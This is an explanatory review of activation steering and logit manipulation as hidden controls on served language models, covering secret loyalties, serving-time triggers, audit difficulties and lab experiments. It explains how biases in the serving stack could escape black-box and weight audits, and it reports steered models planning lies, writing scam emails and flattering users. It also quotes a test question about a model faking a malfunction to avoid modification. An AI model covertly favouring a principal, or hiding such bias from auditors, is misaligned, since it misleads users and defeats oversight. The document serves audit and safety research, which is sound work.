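# Activation steering and logit manipulation as hidden controls on a served AI model

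## How a served model produces text and where a provider can intervene

Activation steering and logit manipulation change what a language model writes while it runs. Activation steering alters the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Logit manipulation alters the scores used to choose the next word. Both leave the model's weights, the stored numbers learned in training, unchanged. Researchers have mostly studied these methods as ways to improve a model's behaviour, such as making it more truthful or less abusive, but the same methods could bias its answers towards a product, a political party or a government.

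Most people reach a language model through a company that runs it for them. The company's serving stack is all the software that turns stored weights and a user's request into an answer. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a conceptual paper on hidden influence over served models, Camargo (2026) argues for keeping the model distinct from the deployed system. If an auditor finds a political slant in a chat window's answers, the source could be the weights or another part of the serving stack. A company could therefore give its service a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to favour a particular person or organisation, even if the weights contained no such disposition.

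### From prompt to token

When a user asks which accounting program a small firm should buy, the serving stack may first add its own text to the question, such as standing instructions from the company or passages from a database. It then splits everything into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The same word can become different tokens. An OpenAI help page for developers gives the example of "time", which has one identifying number with a space in front of it and another without.

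The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector up through a series of layers (96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3). The numbers it computes on the way are its activations, and they last only as long as the processing does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the traffic between layers as a residual stream: a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's position separately. In simplified form, the rule that *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives for layer $\ell$ is

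$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves that layer. Nothing in this rule overwrites the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer has added stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them actively cancels it. Activation steering depends on this property.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix and obtains one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

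$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sampler, a separate program, picks one token according to these probabilities. The stack then appends the token to the text and repeats the cycle. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and a provider can intervene in any of them.

### Changing the activations

The simplest form of activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

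$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is a direction that pushes the model towards some trait or topic, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on texts that show the trait and texts that do not, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, compared a prompt asking about a concept with 152 neutral words and added the difference about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. It did not rescale the vectors, so the size of the push at a given $\alpha$, such as 4, depends on the vector's length. A related method, feature clamping, holds one learned internal feature at a chosen strength whatever the input. Anthropic did this with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its 2024 public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude.

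Many layers compute something of the form $Wh + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ are part of the weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $m$ to the result has the same effect as replacing $b$ with $b + mv$. This matters for auditing because a provider who steers with a constant vector gets exactly the model that editing the weights would have produced, while the file on disk still matches the advertised one byte for byte.

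The practical obstacles to steering a served model are small. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) documents a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The operator sets the steering vector, the layers and the strength in a configuration file and can override all of them for a single request. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering module also built on vLLM.

It is easier to add a steering vector than to control its effect. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, the layers above the insertion point process the altered stream, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts. The last layer is an exception because no layers follow it. Leaving aside a rescaling that most models apply first, the logits are $z = W_U h$, where $W_U$ is the final matrix and $h$ is the last layer's output. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ gives $z' = z + \alpha W_U v$. Steering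 at the last layer therefore adds a number to each logit, which a provider can also do directly.

### Changing the logits

A logit bias is a number $\delta$ that the serving stack adds to the logit of one token before the sampler acts:

$$z' = z + \delta$$

Adding a bias $\delta$ to a token's logit $z$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^\delta$. The odds are the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else, which equals $e^{z}/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over all the other tokens. The bias changes this to $e^{z+\delta}/S$. A bias of +0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.65, for any model and any preceding text.

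When the model answering the accounting question is about to name a product, it might give products A and B a 45% chance each and all others the remaining 10%. (For simplicity, each name is a single token.) If the provider adds 0.5 to the logit of A, the relative weight of A rises from 0.45 to 0.45 × 1.65 = 0.742, and the other weights don't change. Dividing by the new total of 1.292 gives A about 57.4%, B 34.8% and the others 7.7%. About twelve more of every hundred people who ask are then told to buy A, a recommendation the unmodified model would also have made quite often.

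OpenAI openly offers this operation as a setting for developers. The documentation page *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* gives a range from −100 to 100 and confirms that the bias is added to the logits before sampling. OpenAI's help page describes an attempt to get the word "microwave" into recipes. A bias of 1 often did nothing, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often. The formula explains why, since a bias of 1 raises a word's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.3%, while a bias of 5 raises it to 13% and a bias of 10 to 96%. A modest bias changes a word's probability most when the model is already close to undecided, as it may often be in product recommendations and contested political judgements.

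The microwave trial also exposes the crudeness of a constant bias, which acts at every position in the text, including those where the word makes no sense. Camargo's general formula deals with this by letting the added number vary:

$$z'_t(w) = z_t(w) + \lambda\, s_t(w)$$

The score $s_t$ can depend on the question, the text so far, the user and the provider's aim, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Camargo calls the commercial version Probability Placement. It could make an assistant more likely to name a sponsor's product and to use words such as "reliable" next to it.

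### Restricting the tokens and changing the sampling rule

Constrained decoding sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero at each step. Developers use it innocently, for example to force an answer into a format that another program can parse. A provider could also use it to stop the model from naming a rival. In the accounting example, forbidding B would raise A's probability to 81.8% without changing A's logit. Camargo observes that such bans can leave a recognisable sign, because an output that should be common never occurs. A bias leaves no such sign because every answer remains possible.

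The sampling rule is the last place a provider can intervene. Many samplers divide all logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens, and at a temperature of zero the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit. If A and B each had a 45% probability, adding 0.001 to A's logit would make a sampler at zero temperature pick A every time. The table compares these options using rounded figures.

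| What the provider does | A | B | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Adds 0.5 to the logit of A | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.7% |
| Adds 2.4 to the logit of A | 90.0% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Forbids B | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Adds any positive bias to A and always takes the top score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Providers also have older ways of shaping answers, such as hidden instructions in the prompt. The model reads these instructions as text, and users sometimes extract them. Changes to activations and logits add no text to the prompt, so users have no hidden wording to extract.

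### Triggers

A provider can apply these interventions selectively by setting a trigger, the condition that switches an intervention on. In a serving stack, a trigger can be a few lines of code. For example, a classifier, a small model that sorts requests into categories, can determine from the question whether the bias applies. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a company could in theory aim such changes at a demographic group, a political party or one individual, and could withdraw them quickly. Commercial products already use classifiers to switch interventions on, as Anthropic's original safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model showed in June 2026.

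Triggers have been studied in work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model's weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when two conditions hold together, for example American-looking code and the name of a specific company, so it stays inactive during the developer's own tests. A model learns a trained trigger from examples, and it learns imperfectly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), models trained to favour one politician under a narrow condition did so in about 70% of the test conversations that should have set off the behaviour. A trigger in the serving stack is a rule, so it is as reliable as the classifier that detects its condition. It can also use facts that never appear in the conversation, such as the customer's billing country or the date. Camargo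 sketches a system that steers more strongly when a user's profile suggests receptiveness, but stresses that the paper shows only that such designs are feasible and gives no evidence that any major provider uses them.

A trigger also makes a bias harder to detect in overall figures. If the bias of +0.5 applied to only one in every hundred product questions, A's overall share would rise from 45% to about 45.1%, though people asking the affected questions would still get its full effect.

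### Hidden loyalty and the concentration of power

Writers on this subject usually use the term "secret loyalty" and call the favoured party the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this intentionally. The best-known public example may not meet that second condition. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the second definition, though the lack of intent did not make the answers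 any better for readers.

Lamerton and Roger give a measurable definition for loyalties trained into a model's weights. It requires a rise in the probability of outputs favouring the principal, compared with a baseline, that occurs only under the activation condition. The statistical part of this definition also fits the accounting example, where the principal is the maker of A, the rise is about twelve percentage points, and the condition is whatever the classifier detects.

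*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) uses a stricter definition of loyalty, which covers only systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their controller's interests and excludes models that misbehave only on a few rare inputs. A logit bias doesn't meet this definition because it cannot plan or seize an opportunity. The paper's most serious scenario, in which autonomous military systems pass every security test and later carry out a coup, would require AI far more capable than a chatbot with biased outputs.

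Davidson and colleagues' argument about concealment applies even more strongly to steering at serving time. They judged in 2025 that nobody could easily slip a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the training would take a great deal of technical work. Steering takes much less. They also recommend that auditors scrutinise models, their training data and the code used to train them, but a bias in the serving stack leaves no mark on any of these. Banerjee and Aarne include the infrastructure that runs a model among the things to protect from tampering, but rank poisoned training data as the main route of attack.

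Hidden controls are politically worrying because they can be selective as well as secret. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that a small group could use secretly loyal systems to concentrate power, in the extreme case through a coup. A hidden tilt in a model's answers could also help such a group gain power without a coup. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and they warn of briefings that lean towards an adversary's interests. A provider could apply a tilt only to questions about one election, or only to undecided voters, so that checks on other questions or by other users would find balanced answers. Forethought adds that governments have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain speech, and could do the same to AI companies that have built the means to tilt answers. However,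 somebody has to write the rule that applies the tilt, and engineers who work on the serving code may come across it and object.

### Who might notice

The intervention is aimed at users, who have the least evidence for detecting it. They see one answer, or a few, and have no unmodified version to compare them with.

Outside auditors, such as academics, journalists or a regulator without special powers, usually have black-box access, meaning they can only send requests and read answers. They can repeat a question thousands of times and vary the wording. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. For some models, an auditor can run a reference model, a trusted copy of the advertised one. These methods help only if the trigger fires for the auditor's account. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box methods rarely exposed the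 loyalties they had trained into a model unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured.

Auditors with inside access can read the serving code, inspect activations and compare what the provider runs with what it has declared. But they depend on the provider to show them the machines that actually handle public requests. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on a machine, is one way to reduce that dependence.

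## Experiments that change a model's internal activations

Laboratory studies are the best evidence of what a provider could do with activation steering. The researchers run the models themselves, so they can ask the altered and unaltered models the same question and compare the answers. Most of the researchers wanted to improve a model's behaviour or learn how it works, so their findings about hidden influence are a by-product.

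### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe a widely used procedure called Contrastive Activation Addition. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and the other shows its opposite. A question of this kind, printed in *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), asks a model whether it would fake a malfunction to stop developers from modifying an older version of itself. The model reads each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the other letter. The researcher records the residual stream at that letter, at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

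$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(p_i, y_i^{+}) - h(p_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

In this formula $p_i$ is one of the $N$ questions, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that shows the trait, and $y_i^{-}$ is its opposite. If the stream had only three entries and averaged (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) over the first kind of answer and (0.8, 0.5, 1.4) over the second, the steering vector would be (1.2, 0, −0.4). The middle entry is zero because its average is the same in both groups. Steering at a strength of 1.5 would add (1.8, 0, −0.6) to the stream. Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two groups share, but it keeps every systematic difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the answers that showed the trait were also blunter, the vector would push towards bluntness too.

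Li and colleagues tried the vector at every layer with strengths of −1, 0 and +1, kept the layers where it strongly affected the model's behaviour, and then varied the strength between −1.5 and +1.5. A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait. The method needs little data, and *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), a study of social bias, built a vector for each of eight kinds of bias with 300 examples per vector.

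### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A researcher has to choose a trait before building a steering vector for it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large catalogue of directions from the model's own activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They assumed that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, and that it can represent more concepts than its activation vector has entries because the directions are almost at right angles to one another.

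The autoencoder has two layers. The first turns the residual stream $x$ at one token into a long list of feature strengths, none of them below zero:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second tries to rebuild the stream as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt stream plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

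$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty discourages using many features at once, so the network learns to represent each token with a few. The largest of the three networks had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The networks rebuilt the activations imperfectly, accounting for at least 65% of the variation. In the largest network, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues worked halfway through the model's layers, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

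To clamp feature $i$, a researcher replaces its strength with a fixed value $c$. According to the rebuilding formula, this changes the stream by the difference between the new strength and the old one:

$$h' = h + \left(c - f_i(h)\right) d_i$$

Clamping adds $c\,d_i$, an ordinary steering vector, if the feature was inactive, but it adds a smaller multiple of $d_i$, or subtracts one, if the text had already activated the feature.

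### Golden Gate Claude

One of the 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and it was the most active feature when the model read the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. Its weaker activations were less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary, warns against naming features after their strongest examples, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

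Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, later edition, 2026). The week the paper first came out, in May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature turned up. This demonstration, called Golden Gate Claude, stayed online for 24 hours. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how strongly it had turned the feature up.

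In Anthropic's examples, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it described the bridge. Willison's blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, from the day of the demonstration, describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was Golden Gate, for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels ended with the chocolate poured over the bridge and an assurance that pedestrians could still walk along it.

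Users knew the model had been altered, because Anthropic had announced the change and they had to click on a picture of the bridge to reach it. The answers would have revealed the change anyway. The bridge feature is normally active when the text is related to the bridge and inactive during a pretzel recipe, but clamping held it far above its natural range for every question. The topic was also a named landmark, which stands out in a recipe more than a slightly warmer tone towards one brand of chocolate would.

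Anthropic emphasised that it had neither instructed the model to play a bridge nor retrained it. The demonstration therefore showed that a company can change a commercial model's answers to almost any question by altering only its activations, and that the model still writes fluent sentences. It did not show what smaller changes would do.

### Moving subtler dispositions

The same paper has examples in which the feature is closer to a disposition than to a topic. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", the unaltered model explained that the saying was old, but clamping a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum made the model call the user an unmatched genius. With a feature for secrecy clamped at the same multiple, the model used its private notes to plan a lie to the user. Clamping a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum made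 the model write a fraudulent request for money that it would normally refuse. The experimenters chose these examples to check whether they had labelled each feature correctly, so the examples show that such changes are possible but not how often they work.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how strongly a model can be steered before its general abilities suffer. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and added a constant in each feature's direction, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. For details of the method, the post cites the earlier paper, which measures strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the units are the same, the factor of ten that made the model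 claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside the range where scores held up.

Steering within this range could shift the model's opinions substantially. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and raising a "left-wing political ideologies" feature reduced it by 47. (Anthropic reports these as percentages but seems to mean percentage points, since it describes a fall from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.) A provider could therefore have greatly changed this commercial model's answers on a contested question without hurting its score on a standard test of ability.

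The control was imprecise, however. The pro-life feature moved the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration moved it by only 3.9. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Even a "political neutrality and independence" feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 points. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and in its preliminary tests, instructing the model in the prompt was about as effective and precise. Someone who wanted to tilt answers might accept this imprecision, but it could help an auditor, because steering on one issue may also change answers on another.

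These were forced choices between fixed options, with ten samples for each question. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked at written text instead. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. At layer 18 of 32, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Using the difference between the two parties' average activations instead gave only 71.5%. The probe did best at the deepest layer, but Tam avoided that layer because a change there would have no later layers to affect.

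Tam then pushed the activations along this direction by 15% to 30% of the stream's length while the model completed 150 political sentence openings. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model described a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare when pushed left, and a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. It attributed the latter phrase to a real Republican congressman, along with a specific figure for the tax increase. Tam could find no such statement. The model repeatedly invented quotations like this across the prompts, always attributing them to real people or organisations.

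Tam describes the effects as systematic and predictable, which overstates what the printed examples show. In two of the five, the model's position did not follow the direction of steering. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it, and steering it left produced an invented warning from Barack Obama against enlarging the Supreme Court, a view more common on the right. The examples also compare the steered answers with answers generated after Tam had removed the partisan direction, not with the unaltered model's answers. One of the answers generated without the partisan direction also had an invented byline, so steering may not be the only source of the fabrication. Tam's experiment establishes that steering at moderate strengths can sharply change a small model's political register. However, readers who check can fairly easily expose a slanted answer that contains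 false quotations from named politicians.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a related method, changing the outputs of selected attention heads, shifted models' ideological leaning in multiple languages.

Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of a trait, by subtracting average activations as before. Researchers can steer with the vector, or monitor the model by measuring how strongly the trait is present without changing anything. Later work built ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality scales, and combined them to control several traits at once.

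### Steering that depends on the input

All the vectors described so far act on every input. As the previous section explained, a provider can put a trigger in the ordinary code around the model. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model's own activations can also serve as the trigger. Adding a refusal vector to every input usually makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the method was meant to make it refuse only the harmful ones.

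Their method, called CAST, uses two vectors. A behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector $c$ represents a kind of request. The researchers extract both from contrasting examples. While the model reads a request, the software measures how closely the residual stream lines up with $c$ and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$. In simplified form, the rule is

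$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the stream's similarity to } c \text{ passes } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the condition is met, the software adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the answer. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separate the two kinds of request in the training examples. Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that were not among the training examples. The table gives refusal rates for three of their seven models.

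| Model | Harmful requests, unaltered | Harmful requests, CAST | Harmless requests, unaltered | Harmless requests, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The switch worked well, though refusals of harmless requests rose by about one or two in every hundred. Lee and colleagues could also combine conditions, for example to refuse both legal questions and hate speech, or reverse the comparison so that the model refused everything except one subject. Reversal worked better for subjects that differed clearly from the rest, so restricting a model to hate speech excluded other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions. Political topics may be at least as hard to separate from other subjects as legal opinions are.

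Later work has applied the same idea beyond refusal. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) used a condition vector to estimate whether an argument was logically valid and set the direction of steering accordingly. An improved version raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 points. *GAPS* (2026) surveys methods that use probes or controllers to turn steering on, adjust its strength or calibrate it. One of them, DSAS, scales the steering strength with a probe's output instead of turning steering fully on or off.

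These studies establish a mechanism that could give a model a hidden loyalty, but they do not test that use, which is the most troubling one. Refusal is unusually easy to steer and to score, since anyone can see that a model has declined to answer. Lee and colleagues expect that condition vectors could control most other kinds of steering, but their experiments cover only refusal. Biasing how a model compares two candidates would be harder to do cleanly, and the bias would be harder to notice if it appeared in answers it wasn't meant to affect.

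### Side effects of steering

Steering usually changes more than its target, and an outsider may be able to detect the unintended changes. Li and colleagues studied one that matters for safety, the effect on how models respond to harmful requests. They built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness, none of them defined in terms of refusal, and applied them to six open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They sent the models harmful requests from a public benchmark, with and without two simple attacks. One attack told the model not to apologise or add disclaimers, and the other made it begin with a set sentence.

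The share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer rose by as much as 57 percentage points with some vectors and fell by as much as 50 with others. Without an attack the change was typically under 15 points, but steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the share from 4% to 42%, and adding an attack raised it to 80%. The effects did not follow from the names of the traits. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to attack.

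Li and colleagues traced much of this to a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Some steering vectors happened to point partly along this direction and strengthened refusal, while others pointed partly against it and weakened refusal. In five of the six models, the overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect under one of the attacks, but the smallest model showed no such relationship. Removing the overlapping part from each vector usually reduced the change in safety by only 15% to 25%, so a single direction doesn't explain most of the change. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives a likely reason, citing earlier evidence that refusal depends on several directions at once.

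A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed along the refusal direction, also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless questions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar effect when it clamped features in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to strengthen refusal. The model refused more safe requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell even on questions it did answer.

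Steering can also change a model's style. In the *When Steering Shifts Discourse* example about faking a malfunction, the unaltered model declined to deceive and wrote in formal prose. The steered model chose to deceive and joked about being perfect, and the formality rating fell from 2 to 0.

An auditor who doesn't know which loyalty to look for could use these side effects, for example by measuring a sudden change in how often a service refuses harmless questions. But ordinary updates to a model also change its refusals and tone, and if the steering is conditional, the side effects appear only in the answers that trigger it. They should still occur in those answers because, as *GAPS* notes, earlier conditional methods add the whole vector whenever they switch on.

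### Whether the effect belongs to the chosen direction

A change in behaviour after steering does not establish what caused it. A vector labelled "honesty" might work because it pushes the model towards honesty, or because any disturbance of that size would have moved the score. Researchers usually check by comparing their vector with random vectors of equal length. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined this check much more strictly.

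They studied a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim, at layer 28 of the open model Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they equalised the disturbance itself. For each vector $v$ and strength $c$ they measured how far steering changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_w p(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid x)}{p_{cv}(w \mid x)}\right]$$

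Here $p$ is the unaltered model's probabilities, $p_{cv}$ is the steered model's, and the average is over the unrelated prompts. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Luo and colleagues adjusted each steering strength until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11.

The experiment compared the real vector with 960 others, 320 of each of three types. Random vectors could point in any direction. Subspace vectors were also random, but confined to the eight directions in which the model's activations varied most. Coin-toss vectors came from the same prompt pairs as the real one, but a coin toss decided the sign of each pair's difference. On 128 test items, the real vector shifted the gap between the logits of the two possible answers by an average of 4.23.

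| Type of comparison vector | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number that beat the real vector | Share at least half aligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Coin-toss | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random vectors produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so that share of the apparent success came from disturbing the model in directions unrelated to sycophancy. The rest depended on direction, since reversing the real vector reversed the effect, to −3.90.

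The last column of the table measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The four coin-toss vectors that beat the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close relatives of it. Luo and colleagues worked out why a method meant to scramble the vector so often came near to rebuilding it. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ a vector of length 1 in the direction of their average. With $n$ pairs, the part of a coin-toss vector that lies along $u$ typically has size $\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, and its total length is about $\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sqrt{n}$:

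$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

This ratio predicts how widely the cosines spread. For this vector, the ratio was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The ratio does not depend on $n$, so collecting more prompt pairs does not make the comparison cleaner.

Effects also rose with alignment to the real vector, but not in proportion. Vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it already had 73% of its effect. Beating random vectors therefore shows only that a vector points in roughly the right direction.

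The vector failed the full test, which Luo and colleagues set before they saw the results. To pass, it had to beat the random, subspace and coin-toss vectors both on average and on the items it helped least. At the strict threshold they had chosen, it beat the random and subspace vectors on average but not the coin-toss ones. On the items it helped least, it beat none of the three. The test can be passed, since a vector that pushed models to continue English text in French passed it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

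Luo and colleagues tested the anti-sycophancy vector further on Qwen and DeepSeek, using 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the score a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. In those cases, steering had made the model more inclined to contradict users, whether they were right or wrong.

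Luo and colleagues added the analysis of alignment after completing the main test. They checked the spread of the cosines in 21 combinations of prompt set and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, but they measured how effects rise with alignment for only one behaviour at one layer of one model. Even so, an inspector who finds a steering vector in a provider's configuration files cannot trust its label, even if the provider chose it honestly. A company might install a vector against flattery in good faith and end up serving a model that argues with its users. To learn what a vector does, the inspector would have to run the model with and without it on a broad range of questions.

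### From dispositions to loyalties

None of these studies steered a model towards a named person, company or government and then measured whether its advice served the target's interests. Tam came closest, with a direction that separates the two main American parties. Anthropic's political features concern ideologies, and Lee and colleagues' conditions trigger only refusal.

Amplifying a feature for something does not necessarily make a model favour it. Templeton and colleagues found features for famous people and countries, so an autoencoder could well contain one for a particular politician. Amplifying the Golden Gate feature made the model talk about the bridge and claim to be the bridge. Amplifying a politician's feature in the same way might make the model mention the politician constantly, imitate them or recite their biography, none of which would help the politician much. A loyal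 model would have to direct praise or leniency at that person in particular, and the experiments do not establish whether steering along a single direction can produce this. Clamping the sycophancy feature produced praise, but for the user in the conversation.

The scoring methods also miss the most plausible form of the problem, covert political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which does not study steering, defines this bias as treating comparable subjects differently, such as by adding caveats to one side's claims but not the other's. Users can rarely detect it in a single response, because each answer looks reasonable by itself. Multiple-choice questions cannot capture selective caveats, and Tam's sentence openings are too short to contain them. The 2026 paper also found uneven treatment in an advanced model that nobody had steered for the purpose,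 so even a proven slant would not establish that someone had put it there.

The studies also don't settle how the results carry over to today's largest models. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from March 2024, and the biggest model Li and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, they found that larger models reacted more strongly to steering vectors that overlapped with refusal, which gives no reason to expect larger models to be more resistant. Li and colleagues, Tam, and Lee and colleagues all judged each answer separately, and Luo and colleagues had people rate generated answers of at most 64 tokens. These evaluations don't test an adviser's bias over a long conversation with a user who pushes back and asks for reasons. Whether the steered model can report the change, and whether people who talk to it notice, are questions for other experiments.

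## Experiments that change the choice of the next word

A provider can change a model's answer by editing its logits instead of its activations. No later layers transform the edit, so its effect on the next word is simple arithmetic. Finding edits that produce a chosen behaviour over hundreds of words is harder. Researchers have tried methods ranging from one fixed list of biases to a second model that rates every candidate word.

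### One list of biases for every position

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, gave each token in a model's vocabulary its own bias and added the same list at every step of every answer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 128,256 numbers. Nobody chose these numbers by hand. The researchers ran the unmodified model many times on each training problem, 64 times for one set of mathematics problems, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. They then picked random positions in the answers and noted which token stood there and what probability the model had given it. From $K$ such positions they calculated a value for each token $y$:

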